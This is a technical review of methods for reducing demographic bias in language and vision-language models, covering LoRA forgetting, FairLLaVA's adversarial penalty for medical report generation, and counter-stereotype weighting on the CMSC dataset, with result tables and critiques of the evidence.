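Catastrophic forgetting is the severe loss of existing abilities when a model learns something new. The best-known evidence that LoRA limits it comes from Biderman and colleagues. They trained Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics, then tested it on common sense and school science. After instruction training on code, the model averaged 0.509 on these tests with LoRA at rank 64 and 0.414 with full fine-tuning. After mathematics training, LoRA at rank 256 forgot nearly as much as full fine-tuning, averaging 0.567 compared with 0.559 for full fine-tuning.

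LoRA also learned less at low ranks. After four epochs of code training, the model solved 36% of the programming problems at rank 16, 42% at rank 64 and 50% at rank 256, which matched the best result from full fine-tuning. At higher ranks, it generally learned more and forgot more. The debiasing results fit this pattern, since LoRA removed less bias and lost less capability, but the team tried only one rank.

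*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning even when both fitted the new task equally well, so learning less does not fully explain the difference. At large learning rates, though, LoRA could forget more than full fine-tuning. This complicates debiasing, because raising the learning rate is the obvious remedy if the audit's LoRA models were undertrained, but it could also increase forgetting.

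Newer studies suggest that LoRA protects against forgetting less than it seemed to. In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025), LoRA and full fine-tuning caused about the same amount of forgetting. The paper suggests that LoRA's advantage appears mainly when the new task is far from what the model already does. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) also found substantial forgetting with ordinary LoRA, and recovered roughly four percentage points by penalising changes to the weights that matter most for the old tasks. A similar penalty could help with debiasing, but the 22-model audit did not use one.

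Forgetting is harder to prevent when training changes the model's earlier layers. *Model-Dowser* (2026) reports that researchers had usually tested remedies for forgetting in multimodal language models by training only the last layers of the language model. When training extended to earlier layers, those remedies became weak and unstable. In the debiasing experiment, both full fine-tuning and LoRA changed every layer.

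An adapter can also lose what it learned when someone trains it again. *Sparse Spectral LoRA* (2026) first adapted a Qwen model to a medical image dataset called Harvard-FairVLMed, then to questions about pathology slides. With standard LoRA, performance on the first dataset fell by more than 50%. With a variant that splits the adapter into several specialised parts, it fell by only 5%. The experiment measured accuracy, but a debiased model could plausibly lose its debiasing the same way if a customer fine-tunes it for a new job. Keeping the debiasing adapter separate would preserve a copy, but that copy might not work on the changed model.

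### Newer comparisons in text models

In the closest newer comparison, LoRA reduced bias more than prompt tuning, reversing the audit's ranking. *PRIDE* (2025) trained Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B to treat gender-identity terms more neutrally. LoRA, which trained under 0.1% of the parameters, lowered the average bias scores by nearly 40 points from starting values of about 70 to 83. Prompt tuning with ten trained vectors changed the averages by at most 9 points, and it raised Llama 3's score for the term "inter" from 49 to 64. These models read only text, and their training data and objective differed from the audit's. Still, the result makes it unlikely that prompt tuning is always the most aggressive method.

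Results like LLaVA-1.5-13B's also occur in text models. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) applied LoRA to two models, each on the five national personas for which its answers were furthest from those of real people. The distance fell by an average of 17% in Bielik-11B and rose by 14% in Qwen3-4B, although the rise was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. LoRA can evidently help one model and fail in another, so a developer has to measure bias again after training.

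Adapting more layers does not necessarily help. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) used LoRA to make a text model more aware of race when words such as "black" and "white" were ambiguous. The model's implicit bias on word-association prompts fell from 97.3% to 42.4%. Restricting LoRA to selected layers cut the number of LoRA parameters by up to 62.5% and made the reduction in bias more stable than adapting the whole model did.

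LoRA training that doesn't target fairness can widen the gap in performance between groups. In *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), models had to identify the gender of members of the European Parliament. After ordinary LoRA training, Mistral-Large's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 72.8 to 75.3 for men and fell from 44.9 to 32.1 for women. An adapter learns whatever lowers its loss, so Bhosale and colleagues add a penalty on demographic information to LoRA training.

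## Can small adapters teach a model to ignore demographic signals?

Small adapters can narrow differences in report quality between patient groups, but nobody has yet shown that an adapted multimodal model stops encoding a patient's group. The main test case is FairLLaVA (Bhosale et al., CVPR 2026), which trains a LoRA adapter for generating reports on medical images and penalises traces of age, sex and race inside the model.

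Doctors can't see a patient's race in a chest X-ray, and the report seldom mentions it, but neural networks can predict it from the image with high accuracy, as Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) recount in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* A model that writes reports could therefore use a patient's group as a shortcut instead of looking for signs of disease. Bhosale and colleagues aim for reports of equal quality for every group. They show X-rays of two patients with enlarged hearts, one young and one old. LLaVA-Rad, an existing report-writing model, mentioned the enlargement only for the young patient, while FairLLaVA mentioned it for both.

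### How the training works

FairLLaVA combines a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna language model with BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP for biomedical images. Training starts with the projector alone. The LoRA adapter then joins it, along with a small classifier, while the vision encoder and the language model's original weights stay frozen. Each step of this main stage has three parts:

1. The model processes a batch of images, and the method pools its hidden states (internal vectors) into one vector *h* per patient.
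2. The classifier *φ* learns to predict the patient's age group, sex and race from *h*. This update changes only the classifier.
3. The classifier is now frozen, and the LoRA adapter and projector change so that *h* helps it less. The same update also trains them to write the correct report.

For a batch of *B* patients with group labels *a*ᵢ and vectors *h*ᵢ, the classifier minimises its ordinary prediction error:

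$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DAC}} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i}\log \phi(a_i \mid h_i)$$

The adapter and projector minimise a penalty on demographic information:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DIM}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i}\log \phi(a_i \mid h_i) - \frac{1}{B(B-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\log \phi(a_i \mid h_j)$$

They also minimise the usual language loss for the image *v*, the instruction *u* and the reference report *r*:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} = -\sum_{i,t}\log p(r_{i,t} \mid v_i, u, r_{i,1}, \dots, r_{i,t-1})$$

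The total is a weighted sum of the three, with a separate classifier and penalty for each attribute.

Suppose a batch contains one woman and one man, and the classifier gives each patient's true sex a probability of 0.9 and the other sex 0.1. The first term of the penalty is ln 0.9. The second term pairs each patient's label with the other patient's vector, which gives ln 0.1. The penalty is ln 0.9 − ln 0.1 = 2.20. If the classifier cannot distinguish the sexes and gives each a probability of 0.5, both terms are ln 0.5 and the penalty is 0.

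The formula comes from *CLUB* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2020), which uses it as an upper limit on mutual information. *CLUB* proves that the limit holds when the true probability of each label given the vector is known. With a learned classifier, the guarantee depends on how good the classifier is. A penalty of zero can mean that *h* contains no information about sex, or only that this classifier can't detect it.

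The penalty can also fall below zero. If an update causes the classifier to assign the true sex a probability of only 0.1, the penalty is −2.20, but *h* still separates men from women perfectly, so a new classifier could predict sex from it. FairLLaVA guards against this by retraining the classifier at every step.

The classifiers add only about 57,000 parameters. Training on the largest dataset took about 17 hours on eight Nvidia RTX A6000 GPUs.

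### Results on chest X-rays

The largest dataset, MIMIC-CXR, has about 400,000 training images and 2,500 test images, with English reports from a Boston hospital. Bhosale and colleagues compared FairLLaVA with three other debiasing methods and seven general or medical models of about 4 to 27 billion parameters. FairLLaVA had the best equity-scaled score, which combines quality with equality, in 7 of 12 combinations of metric and attribute.

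The table shows how the scores changed from LLaVA-Rad, the closest model without debiasing, to FairLLaVA. BLEU-1 counts matching words, and BLEU-4 counts matching four-word sequences. RadGraph-F1 compares the findings, body parts and relations in the generated and reference reports, and GREEN uses a language model to look for clinically significant errors.

| Metric | Overall quality | Race gap | Age gap | Gender gap | Scaled, race | Scaled, age | Scaled, gender |
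|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 38.2 → 34.9 | 6.22 → 1.61 | 3.61 → 0.59 | 0.36 → 0.40 | 5.3 → 13.4 | 8.3 → 21.9 | 28.1 → 24.9 |
| BLEU-4 | 15.4 → 13.9 | 6.20 → 0.61 | 3.39 → 1.01 | 0.23 → 0.45 | 2.1 → 8.7 | 3.5 → 6.9 | 12.5 → 9.6 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 29.8 → 28.5 | 6.20 → 3.50 | 19.97 → 5.60 | 2.23 → 0.47 | 4.1 → 6.3 | 1.4 → 4.1 | 9.2 → 19.4 |
| GREEN | 35.8 → 34.3 | 8.02 → 9.97 | 16.91 → 12.29 | 2.29 → 1.80 | 4.0 → 3.1 | 2.0 → 2.8 | 10.9 → 12.3 |

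Nine of the twelve gaps narrowed, most strikingly the age gap on RadGraph-F1. Overall quality fell by 4% to 10%, depending on the metric, so the abstract's claim that the method does not compromise overall performance is too strong for this dataset. The published tables also don't include a run with the same training but no penalty, so it is unclear how much of the change the penalty causes.

The wider race gap on GREEN matters because GREEN is meant to measure clinical errors. Part of the gap may come from differences in age and gender between the racial groups. When the team compared racial groups only within the same age and gender, the gap narrowed from 6.30 to 4.78.

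Small groups make all these gaps uncertain. One supplementary analysis of 2,000 test cases includes only 51 Hispanic patients, 77 Asian patients and 87 patients in the youngest age group. Groups this small can heavily affect the gap between the best and worst groups. The team resampled the test cases and found wide confidence intervals, which do not account for variation between training runs. A gap that is not statistically significant can still be large. *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (2026) found no significant differences by gender, age or race, but its quality score averaged 1.13 for white women and 0.92 for other women.

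### Matched patients and other datasets

Differences between groups can also reflect differences in illness. Bhosale and colleagues therefore matched each patient with the most similar patient from another group. Matched patients had to have the same labelled findings, and their images had to have a similarity of at least 0.7 according to a separate encoder. The table shows the gaps between matched patients.

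| Attribute | RadGraph-F1 | GREEN |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 13.71 → 6.65 | 24.45 → 23.08 |
| Age | 27.44 → 20.34 | 21.44 → 17.65 |
| Gender | 17.93 → 16.92 | 21.60 → 18.90 |

All six gaps narrowed, which suggests that the model relied less on demographic cues. The remaining gaps are hard to interpret because reports can differ in quality even for patients in the same group. Matching patients within a group would show how much of each gap is ordinary variation, but the paper gives no such figure. The labels also may not reflect differences in severity.

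FairLLaVA made much less difference on PadChest, a Spanish collection with about 87,000 training images. Every gap narrowed and overall quality rose, but only slightly. The age gap on GREEN fell from 31.5 to 30.5, which is still very large next to an overall score of 40.0.

On HAM10000, a dataset of about 10,000 skin lesion images, FairLLaVA had the best scaled score in five of six comparisons. Its gender-scaled diagnostic accuracy rose from 14.1 to 19.6. The paper does not give the raw gaps for this dataset. Language models also produced the reference answers, although the team filtered them for agreement with the known diagnosis.

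### Which layer to debias

The team compared hidden states from the first, middle and last layers and an average of all three. The middle layer (layer 16) gave the smallest gap in five of six comparisons on MIMIC-CXR. For example, the race gap on BLEU-4 was 0.61 with the middle layer and at least 3.07 with the other options. The last layer did better only on the age gap for RadGraph-F1, which was 3.90, compared with 5.60 for the middle layer. Averaging gave the best overall quality but wider gaps than the middle layer.

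One explanation is that the model combines visual evidence in its middle layers and selects words in its last ones. A penalty on the middle layers could then influence which findings the model reports and still leave enough layers to produce fluent text. The experiment covers one model and one dataset, so the best layer may be different for others.

### Resampling, reweighting and an adversary

Resampling balances the training data by repeating cases from small groups and dropping some from large ones. Reweighting keeps every case but gives those from small groups more influence on the loss. The adversarial baseline first trains a demographic classifier, then trains the report-writing model against it. The table gives the results on MIMIC-CXR when each method targets all three attributes.

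| Method | RadGraph-F1 gaps (race / age / gender) | RadGraph-F1 quality | GREEN gaps (race / age / gender) | GREEN quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Rad | 6.2 / 20.0 / 2.2 | 29.8 | 8.0 / 16.9 / 2.3 | 35.8 |
| Resampling | 7.7 / 7.5 / 0.6 | 25.6 | 15.3 / 16.1 / 1.2 | 34.6 |
| Reweighting | 5.3 / 8.6 / 1.1 | 20.8 | 5.5 / 14.9 / 0.0 | 24.4 |
| Adversarial classifier | 3.5 / 1.6 / 0.6 | 10.6 | 3.0 / 11.3 / 0.3 | 9.4 |
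| FairLLaVA | 3.5 / 5.6 / 0.5 | 28.5 | 10.0 / 12.3 / 1.8 | 34.3 |

FairLLaVA has the best balance of quality and fairness on RadGraph-F1. On GREEN, reweighting narrows two of the three gaps more than FairLLaVA does, with age the exception, but it cuts overall quality by about a third. The adversarial method narrows gaps mainly by making the reports bad for everyone.

FairLLaVA's advantage is smaller when each method targets only one attribute. It had the best scaled score of the three methods for the targeted attribute in only 5 of 12 cases. Reweighting beat it on all four metrics for gender.

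Balancing the number of cases per group has limits because the largest group doesn't always receive the best reports. White patients are the largest racial group in MIMIC-CXR, yet none of the models did best for them. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in AI-Based Medical Text Generation*, found that report length and the number of diseases also influence the scores. Black patients received higher scores than white patients on word overlap but mostly lower ones on clinical findings. The gender imbalance in scores persisted when the team increased the number of male cases to match the female cases.

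Chen, Wang and colleagues instead train on the cases in each batch that the model handles worst. This reduced gaps by 35% on average across report writing and report summarisation, usually without a significant loss of quality. Bhosale and colleagues report scaled scores of about 69 for FairLLaVA and 24 for this older method on a test of clinical findings. But the older method used R2Gen, a much smaller model, so the comparison is weak evidence of which debiasing technique is better.

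The adversarial baseline collapsed, although FairLLaVA also trains against a classifier. Bhosale and colleagues attribute the damage to training the baseline's classifier in advance, which they think makes it remove clinically useful information. Their ablation suggests that this is only part of the cause. FairLLaVA's GREEN score was 33.1 with a pretrained, frozen classifier for age and 34.1 when the classifier learned alongside the model, while the full adversarial baseline scored 9.4. The baseline also targeted three attributes and several layers, and either could have contributed.

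### Helping one group at another's expense

Reducing bias on one attribute can increase it on another. When FairLLaVA targeted only age, the race gap on RadGraph-F1 was 4.12, compared with 3.59 for LLaVA-Rad, and the gender gap was 1.61, compared with 1.17. Each gap compares patients who share the other two attributes, so differences in the mix of patients are unlikely to explain the larger gaps.

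The attributes overlap in the data and in the model. If one racial group in a dataset is older on average, removing signs of age also removes some information about race. This sometimes helps. The version that targeted only race scored higher on gender-scaled RadGraph-F1 (27.3) than the version that targeted gender (23.1).

Targeting all three attributes together gave more balanced results, but the developer still has to choose how to weight them. In the three settings Bhosale and colleagues tested, each attribute scored best when it had the largest weight, and the race-scaled RadGraph-F1 score ranged from 2.8 to 5.6. Their main setting gives age a weight of 0.6, race 0.2 and gender 0.1, roughly in proportion to LLaVA-Rad's gaps, though a hospital could reasonably choose other priorities.

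### Could a fresh classifier still recover the group?

A new classifier trained on the hidden states of the finished, frozen FairLLaVA model would probably recover at least some demographic information, but the paper doesn't report this test. The classifier used during training can't substitute for a new one, because the model learned specifically to defeat that one during training.

*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) showed that the original classifier can miss demographic information that a new one detects. Elazar and Goldberg trained a small text model to classify the sentiment of tweets while hiding the writer's race from an adversary, a classifier trained to predict it. The adversary's accuracy fell to 49%, about the level of guessing, but a new classifier with the same design reached 56% on the same data and 59.7% on unseen tweets.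 Using larger adversaries or several at once reduced the leak but did not remove it.

In FairLLaVA, the frozen vision encoder keeps supplying whatever demographic information it encodes, and the classifier receives only a pooled vector. Individual tokens could still carry demographic information that is lost in pooling, and other layers could carry it too. *Inverting the Hidden* (2026) found that simple classifiers could predict attributes such as gender and youth better than chance at every layer tested in LLaVA and Qwen models without such debiasing.

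Incomplete removal of demographic signals can still reduce unfairness. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) applied LEACE, a linear erasure method, to the outputs of frozen chest X-ray encoders. Afterwards, a nonlinear classifier could still identify sex almost perfectly from RAD-DINO's outputs, with an AUROC of 0.994, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With BiomedCLIP, the nonlinear classifier's AUROC for age fell from 0.820 to 0.561.

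They then trained diagnostic classifiers on these vectors and measured how often patients with disease were wrongly labelled healthy. With BiomedCLIP, erasure reduced the gap between patients under 40 and the largest age group from 16.7 percentage points to 5.4, with the younger patients still missed more often. With RAD-DINO, the gap fell from 13.6 to 10.1 points. But with BiomedCLIP, the rate for patients over 80 went from 2.7 points below that of the largest group to 3.5 points above it. These were classifiers rather than report writers, but the results show that a diagnostic gap can narrow while demographic information remains available. The quality gaps therefore test whether patients benefit from FairLLaVA, and a newly trained classifier would test whether it removes demographic information.

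### When demographic information is useful

Removing demographic information completely may not be desirable. Petersen and colleagues argue that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness in medical imaging. If a model's internal vectors have exactly the same distribution for two groups, its predictions must too, which creates errors whenever a disease is more common in one group. Suppose 30% of one group and 10% of another have a disease, and the model diagnoses it in 20% of each. It must miss at least a third of the sick patients in the first group, and at least half of its diagnoses in the second must be wrong.

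The same problem can arise even when a disease is equally common in both groups. If one group tends to have more severe disease, forcing the vectors to match could hide that difference. Reports make the problem harder because they cover many findings, and a fully accurate set of findings may itself indicate the patient's group.

FairLLaVA's penalty only discourages demographic information, while the language loss pushes the model to keep whatever helps it write accurate reports. To test this balance, Bhosale and colleagues compared how often common findings appeared in the original and generated reports. The largest shift was for support devices in Asian patients, which fell from 77.9% in the original reports to 70.1% in the generated ones. Most other shifts were below 5 points. But the comparison included only findings labelled positive in at least 70% of a group's cases, so it doesn't cover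 rare diseases. Pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, was included with rates of 74% and 78% in two groups. Rates that high suggest that the labels may count reports that mention the condition only to rule it out.

FairLLaVA also needs demographic labels during training, but not when the model is in use. The paper suggests predicting missing labels from the X-rays. An existing tool predicted sex with an AUC of at least 0.95 on both X-ray datasets and race with an AUC of 0.89 on MIMIC-CXR, but it put only 73% to 80% of patients in the right age group. The paper does not report results for a model trained on predicted labels. Prediction errors concentrated in particular groups could weaken the penalty for the patients it is meant to help.

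### Other adapters

An adapter can also directly target differences in accuracy between groups. *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, in images of the retina. One version, FR-LoRA, adds the accuracy gap between groups to the loss. Because accuracy has no useful gradient, FR-LoRA computes the gap from the average probability of the correct answer instead. Another version, GR-LoRA, gives smaller groups more weight.

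| Adapter | Overall accuracy | Non-Hispanic | Hispanic | Unknown ethnicity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 53.50% | 53.41% | 56.58% | 52.78% | 3.80 points |
| FR-LoRA | 53.55% | 53.47% | 57.89% | 51.85% | 6.04 points |
| GR-LoRA | 53.15% | 53.14% | 53.95% | 52.78% | 1.17 points |

Gu and colleagues emphasise that GR-LoRA narrowed the gap by 69%, but it did so by lowering accuracy among Hispanic patients, who had the highest accuracy under ordinary LoRA. No group became more accurate. The percentages match 43 correct answers out of 76 under ordinary LoRA and 41 under GR-LoRA, so the 69% reduction depends on two patients. FR-LoRA's wider gap similarly comes from one more correct answer among Hispanic patients and one fewer in the unknown group. With a weaker or stronger penalty, FR-LoRA's gap was about 2 points.

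All of these adapters were barely better than guessing on a yes-or-no question, so their small gaps mean little. In *Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection* (2025), the same Qwen model, without training, reached 64.9% on a version of the dataset that includes clinical notes. Its gaps were also larger, from 5.1 points for gender to 13.2 for ethnicity.

Outside medicine, researchers have tried adapters that control the model's output more directly. *Bias Mitigation in Audio-Enabled LLMs through Adversarial Training and Distillation Methods* (2026) first uses adversarial training to make a "gender-unaware" version of a speech model. It then trains a LoRA adapter on a fresh copy of the original. The adapter learns to match the gender-unaware version on prompts about gender and the original on ordinary prompts. Matching the original explicitly trains the adapter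 to preserve normal behaviour, which could help avoid the damage that adversarial training did to medical reports.

*Acmite* (2026), a method for text-only models, penalises changes in the next-token probabilities instead of information in hidden states. It compares the model's predictions with and without stereotype-related information. If that information raises the probability of "she" from 0.5 to 0.8 and lowers "he" from 0.5 to 0.2, the KL divergence is 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4 = 0.19. The model can still represent gender, but training penalises it when the stereotype changes its answer. The method would suit an assistant that needs to describe people accurately without guessing their jobs from their gender. The penalty alone can't correct a bias in the neutral prediction, because the divergence is zero when both predictions favour the same stereotype equally.

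## How much do balanced data and counter-stereotype weighting help?

Fine-tuning on balanced data usually lowers the bias scores of multimodal language models, and giving extra weight to examples that contradict a model's stereotypes lowers them further. The main evidence comes from Cheng and colleagues (ICCV 2025), who presented the CMSC dataset and a training method called counter-stereotype debiasing. Their method keeps the usual training answers and changes only each example's weight.

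### Why balanced data can leave a model biased

Counterfactual data augmentation began with text. For a training sentence such as "he is a doctor", researchers add a copy with "she", so that both versions occur equally often. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) traces the method to a 2019 paper by Zmigrod and colleagues that dealt only with gender. The added sentences can be simplistic or unlike real text, and training on them can weaken a model's general language ability. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) therefore uses a large language model to write richer context around them. The equivalent for images is a set of pictures showing the same scene with different people.

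A model can learn gender bias even from a dataset balanced by gender. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) trained an image classifier to recognise activities such as cooking, using photographs in which men and women appeared equally often with every activity. They then trained a second classifier to guess a person's gender from the activity labels alone. It was right 54% of the time with the true labels, close to the 50% expected by chance, but 75% of the time with the first classifier's outputs. That was only slightly below the 77% it reached with outputs from a model trained on unbalanced photographs. Wang and colleagues suggest that unlabelled details cause this bias. If children often appear in cooking pictures, a model may treat a child as a sign of cooking. Since children also appear with women more often than with men, the model will then predict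 cooking too often for women.

Generated pictures that differ only in the person shown should remove many such cues. But the model still has its earlier associations when it trains on the new data, and ordinary fine-tuning weights every example equally regardless of them. Cheng and colleagues compare this to diluting an acid with water instead of neutralising it with an alkali.

The comparison slightly understates the effect of ordinary training, because its loss is already larger for examples the model gets wrong. The loss is 0.11 when the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, and 1.61 when it gives it 0.2. A model that misses male nurses already learns more from an example of a male nurse than from one of a female nurse, and counter-stereotype weighting increases that difference.

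### Two sets of generated pictures

The largest earlier dataset of this kind is SocialCounterfactuals, the 171,000 pictures that Howard and colleagues used to test LLaVA and other models for toxic text. To build it, Howard, Madasu and colleagues (*SocialCounterfactuals*, 2023) wrote 54,080 captions covering 260 occupations and generated 100 candidate pictures for each. They then used CLIP to remove pictures that didn't match their captions or clearly show the intended attributes, and another classifier to remove explicit content. In a sample of the race-and-gender sets, the last filter raised the share of pictures that matched their captions from 90.8% to 97.5%.

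Training CLIP on the generated pictures lowered the average MaxSkew for combinations of race and gender in image search from 1.02 to 0.77 on occupations left out of the training data. On PATA, a collection of real photographs, it fell from 0.323 to 0.283, a modest reduction in bias. CLIP's accuracy on the ImageNet object-recognition test also fell, from 59.3% to 55.4%.

SocialCounterfactuals covers only occupations. CMSC is smaller, with about 60,000 pictures, but it covers 18 social concepts in three groups:

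- **Personality:** compassionate, belligerent, authority, pleasant, unpleasant
- **Responsibility:** tool user, weapon user, career, family, chef working, earning money
- **Education:** middle school, high school, university, good student, bad student, science, arts

For each concept, Cheng and colleagues used Stable Diffusion XL to generate 100 pictures of each of 28 kinds of person, covering every combination of two genders, two age groups and seven races. To vary race, they used Prompt-to-Prompt, which reuses the generator's internal attention maps so that changing one word of the prompt leaves most of the picture unchanged.

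They used CLIP to discard pictures that didn't fit the prompt, and three experts voted on the quality and suitability of the rest. If the pictures for one group were poor, they discarded the whole set. They also removed pictures from concepts and groups that had too many good ones, to keep the numbers balanced. These steps removed about 80% of the pictures, leaving 48,134 for training and 12,019 for testing.

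### Does a wider range of concepts help?

Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned four models on each dataset without special weighting, then tested them on FairFace, a collection of real faces. The table gives MinSkew@C, which is the Skew of the group each label most under-represents, averaged across labels. A fair model scores 0.

| Model | Original | Trained on SocialCounterfactuals | Trained on CMSC |
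|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | −2.88 | −1.78 | −1.02 |
| LLaVA-13B | −3.36 | −1.79 | −1.31 |
| Qwen-VL-7B | −1.63 | −1.82 | −1.39 |
| Bunny-8B | −1.14 | −1.10 | −1.00 |

CMSC worked better for all four models, even though it has about a third as many pictures. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to its wider range of concepts, which is plausible, but the two datasets also came from different image generators and went through different filters.

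FairFace also lacks correct answers for this test, because nobody has labelled its faces with occupations or personalities. In an earlier 2024 version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues say they took the labels from SocialCounterfactuals. The scores can therefore show whether a model spreads those labels evenly across groups, but not whether it assigns them correctly.

A second experiment better isolates the effect of the range of concepts, since all the pictures come from CMSC. The team trained LLaVA-7B and Qwen-VL-7B on one concept group at a time and tested them on all three groups. This table gives MaxSkew@C, the average Skew of the most over-represented group.

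| Model | Training data | Personality | Responsibility | Education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | None | 2.50 | 2.22 | 3.98 |
| LLaVA-7B | Personality | 1.67 | 2.20 | 3.18 |
| LLaVA-7B | Responsibility | 1.74 | 1.44 | 2.77 |
| LLaVA-7B | Education | 1.78 | 1.57 | 2.44 |
| Qwen-VL-7B | None | 2.58 | 2.27 | 2.41 |
| Qwen-VL-7B | Personality | 1.25 | 0.35 | 2.35 |
| Qwen-VL-7B | Responsibility | 1.90 | 0.12 | 2.39 |
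| Qwen-VL-7B | Education | 1.68 | 0.22 | 2.35 |

Training on one group of concepts often reduced bias on the others, but the size of the reduction varied widely. Training on personality pictures removed most of Qwen-VL's bias on responsibility but almost none of LLaVA's. Qwen-VL's education score hardly changed even when the model was trained on education.

Training on a narrow set of concepts could also increase bias. On FairFace, Qwen-VL's MinSkew went from −1.63 to −3.16 after training on personality and to −3.47 after training on responsibility. Assuming natural logarithms, the most neglected group typically received a label at about 20% of the expected rate before training and about 3% or 4% after. Training on all 18 concepts avoided this, which is the best argument for a broad dataset. LLaVA-7B improved on FairFace whichever group of concepts it was trained on, so the risk depends on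 the model.

### How the weighting works

Counter-stereotype debiasing starts by measuring the model's Skew for every pairing of an attribute and a concept, such as "female" and "nurse". Each picture then receives one value, the Skew with the largest absolute size among that person's race, gender and age. The Social Fairness Loss multiplies the picture's ordinary loss ℒᵢ by a weight based on this value:

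$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{fair}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{-\text{Skew}_i}\,\mathcal{L}_i$$

A Skew of +0.7 gives a weight of 0.50 and a Skew of −0.7 gives 2.01. The exponential undoes the logarithm in Skew, so the weight is a group's true share divided by its predicted share. If women are half of the true nurses but 80% of the predicted ones, each picture of a female nurse gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.63 and each picture of a male nurse gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. With equal numbers of pictures, men then carry 80% of the total weight, compared with 20% of the model's predictions.

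The method also resamples the data before each pass. For a picture with a positive Skew, it draws a random number between 0 and Skew + *τ* and keeps the picture only if the number exceeds the Skew. The chance of keeping it is therefore

$$P(\text{keep}) = \frac{\tau}{\text{Skew} + \tau}$$

Cheng and colleagues set the threshold *τ* to 1, so a picture with a Skew of 1 stays half the time and one with a Skew of 3 stays a quarter of the time. Pictures with a negative Skew always stay, and the method duplicates some of them. It keeps a running total of the absolute Skew for each attribute and concept, and whenever the total passes 1, it adds a second copy of the current picture and resets the total to zero. The male nurses in the example have a Skew of −0.92, so every second one gets a copy.

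The two steps have a stronger effect together than either has alone. The female nurses have a Skew of 0.47, so 68% of them remain, each with a weight of 0.63. Male nurses average 1.5 copies, each with a weight of 2.5, which gives them about 90% of the total weight. That could create the opposite stereotype if the values stayed fixed, so the method needs to measure Skew again as the model changes.

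Using one value per picture causes a different problem for people with several attributes. Suppose a model overpredicts "nurse" for women, with a Skew of +0.47, and underpredicts it for Black people, with a Skew of −0.60. The formula uses the second value for a picture of a Black female nurse, which gives the picture a weight of 1.82. This weight corrects the racial bias but also strengthens the link between women and nursing. The weights also have no upper limit. An average Skew of −3.36, LLaVA-13B's original score on FairFace, corresponds to a weight of 29, and a group that never receives a label would have an infinite weight.

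### Results on four models

Cheng and colleagues compared their method with plain fine-tuning on the same CMSC pictures and with a version of POPE. POPE was originally a test of whether a model reports seeing objects that aren't there, and the paper doesn't explain how the team adapted it for debiasing. POPE is a weak baseline here, so the comparison with plain fine-tuning is more informative. Each cell lists MinSkew@C, then MaxSkew@C.

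| Model | Test | Original | POPE | Plain fine-tuning | Counter-stereotype debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | CMSC | −1.62 / 1.48 | −2.54 / 1.12 | −0.71 / 0.81 | −0.49 / 0.56 |
| LLaVA-13B | CMSC | −1.67 / 0.54 | −2.25 / 1.15 | −1.51 / 0.46 | −0.82 / 0.42 |
| Qwen-VL-7B | CMSC | −1.51 / 1.10 | −2.24 / 1.76 | −0.82 / 1.02 | −0.62 / 0.72 |
| Bunny-8B | CMSC | −1.58 / 1.42 | −2.81 / 1.73 | −0.82 / 0.90 | −0.77 / 0.16 |
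| LLaVA-7B | FairFace | −2.88 / 0.65 | −1.59 / 0.61 | −1.02 / 0.49 | −0.86 / 0.40 |
| LLaVA-13B | FairFace | −3.36 / 0.59 | −0.95 / 0.41 | −1.31 / 0.41 | −0.71 / 0.38 |
| Qwen-VL-7B | FairFace | −1.63 / 0.85 | −1.32 / 0.92 | −1.39 / 0.69 | −0.77 / 0.26 |
| Bunny-8B | FairFace | −1.14 / 0.53 | −1.37 / 0.49 | −1.00 / 0.42 | −0.90 / 0.26 |

The weighted method has the best score in every cell, and its advantage is clearest with LLaVA-13B. On CMSC, that model typically assigned a label to its most neglected groups at 19% of their true rate before training, 22% after plain fine-tuning and 44% with the weighting.

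LLaVA-13B is an exception. In the other three models, plain fine-tuning produced between 78% and 94% of the improvement in MinSkew on CMSC, so most of the gain came from the balanced pictures. The weighting mattered more for MaxSkew in Qwen-VL and Bunny, where plain fine-tuning produced only 19% and 41% of the improvement.

The ablation tests resampling and loss weighting separately and together. For LLaVA-13B on CMSC, each alone raised MinSkew from −1.51 to −1.04, and using both raised it to −0.82. For Qwen-VL, MinSkew was −0.64 with loss weighting alone and only slightly higher, at −0.62, with both. Each step alone beat plain fine-tuning in nearly every comparison, but the tables give no margins of error, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

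One figure also looks like a mistake. LLaVA-7B has the same FairFace MinSkew, −0.8622, whether its weighted training used CMSC or SocialCounterfactuals. Training on two different datasets is unlikely to produce scores that match to four decimal places.

More importantly, the tables don't include how often the models chose the correct concept. Random guessing would produce a Skew near zero on balanced data, so a lower Skew doesn't by itself show that a model has learned to recognize a male nurse by his uniform and setting. The team also didn't test whether the models could still describe a person's gender, race or age.

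### Little damage to other abilities

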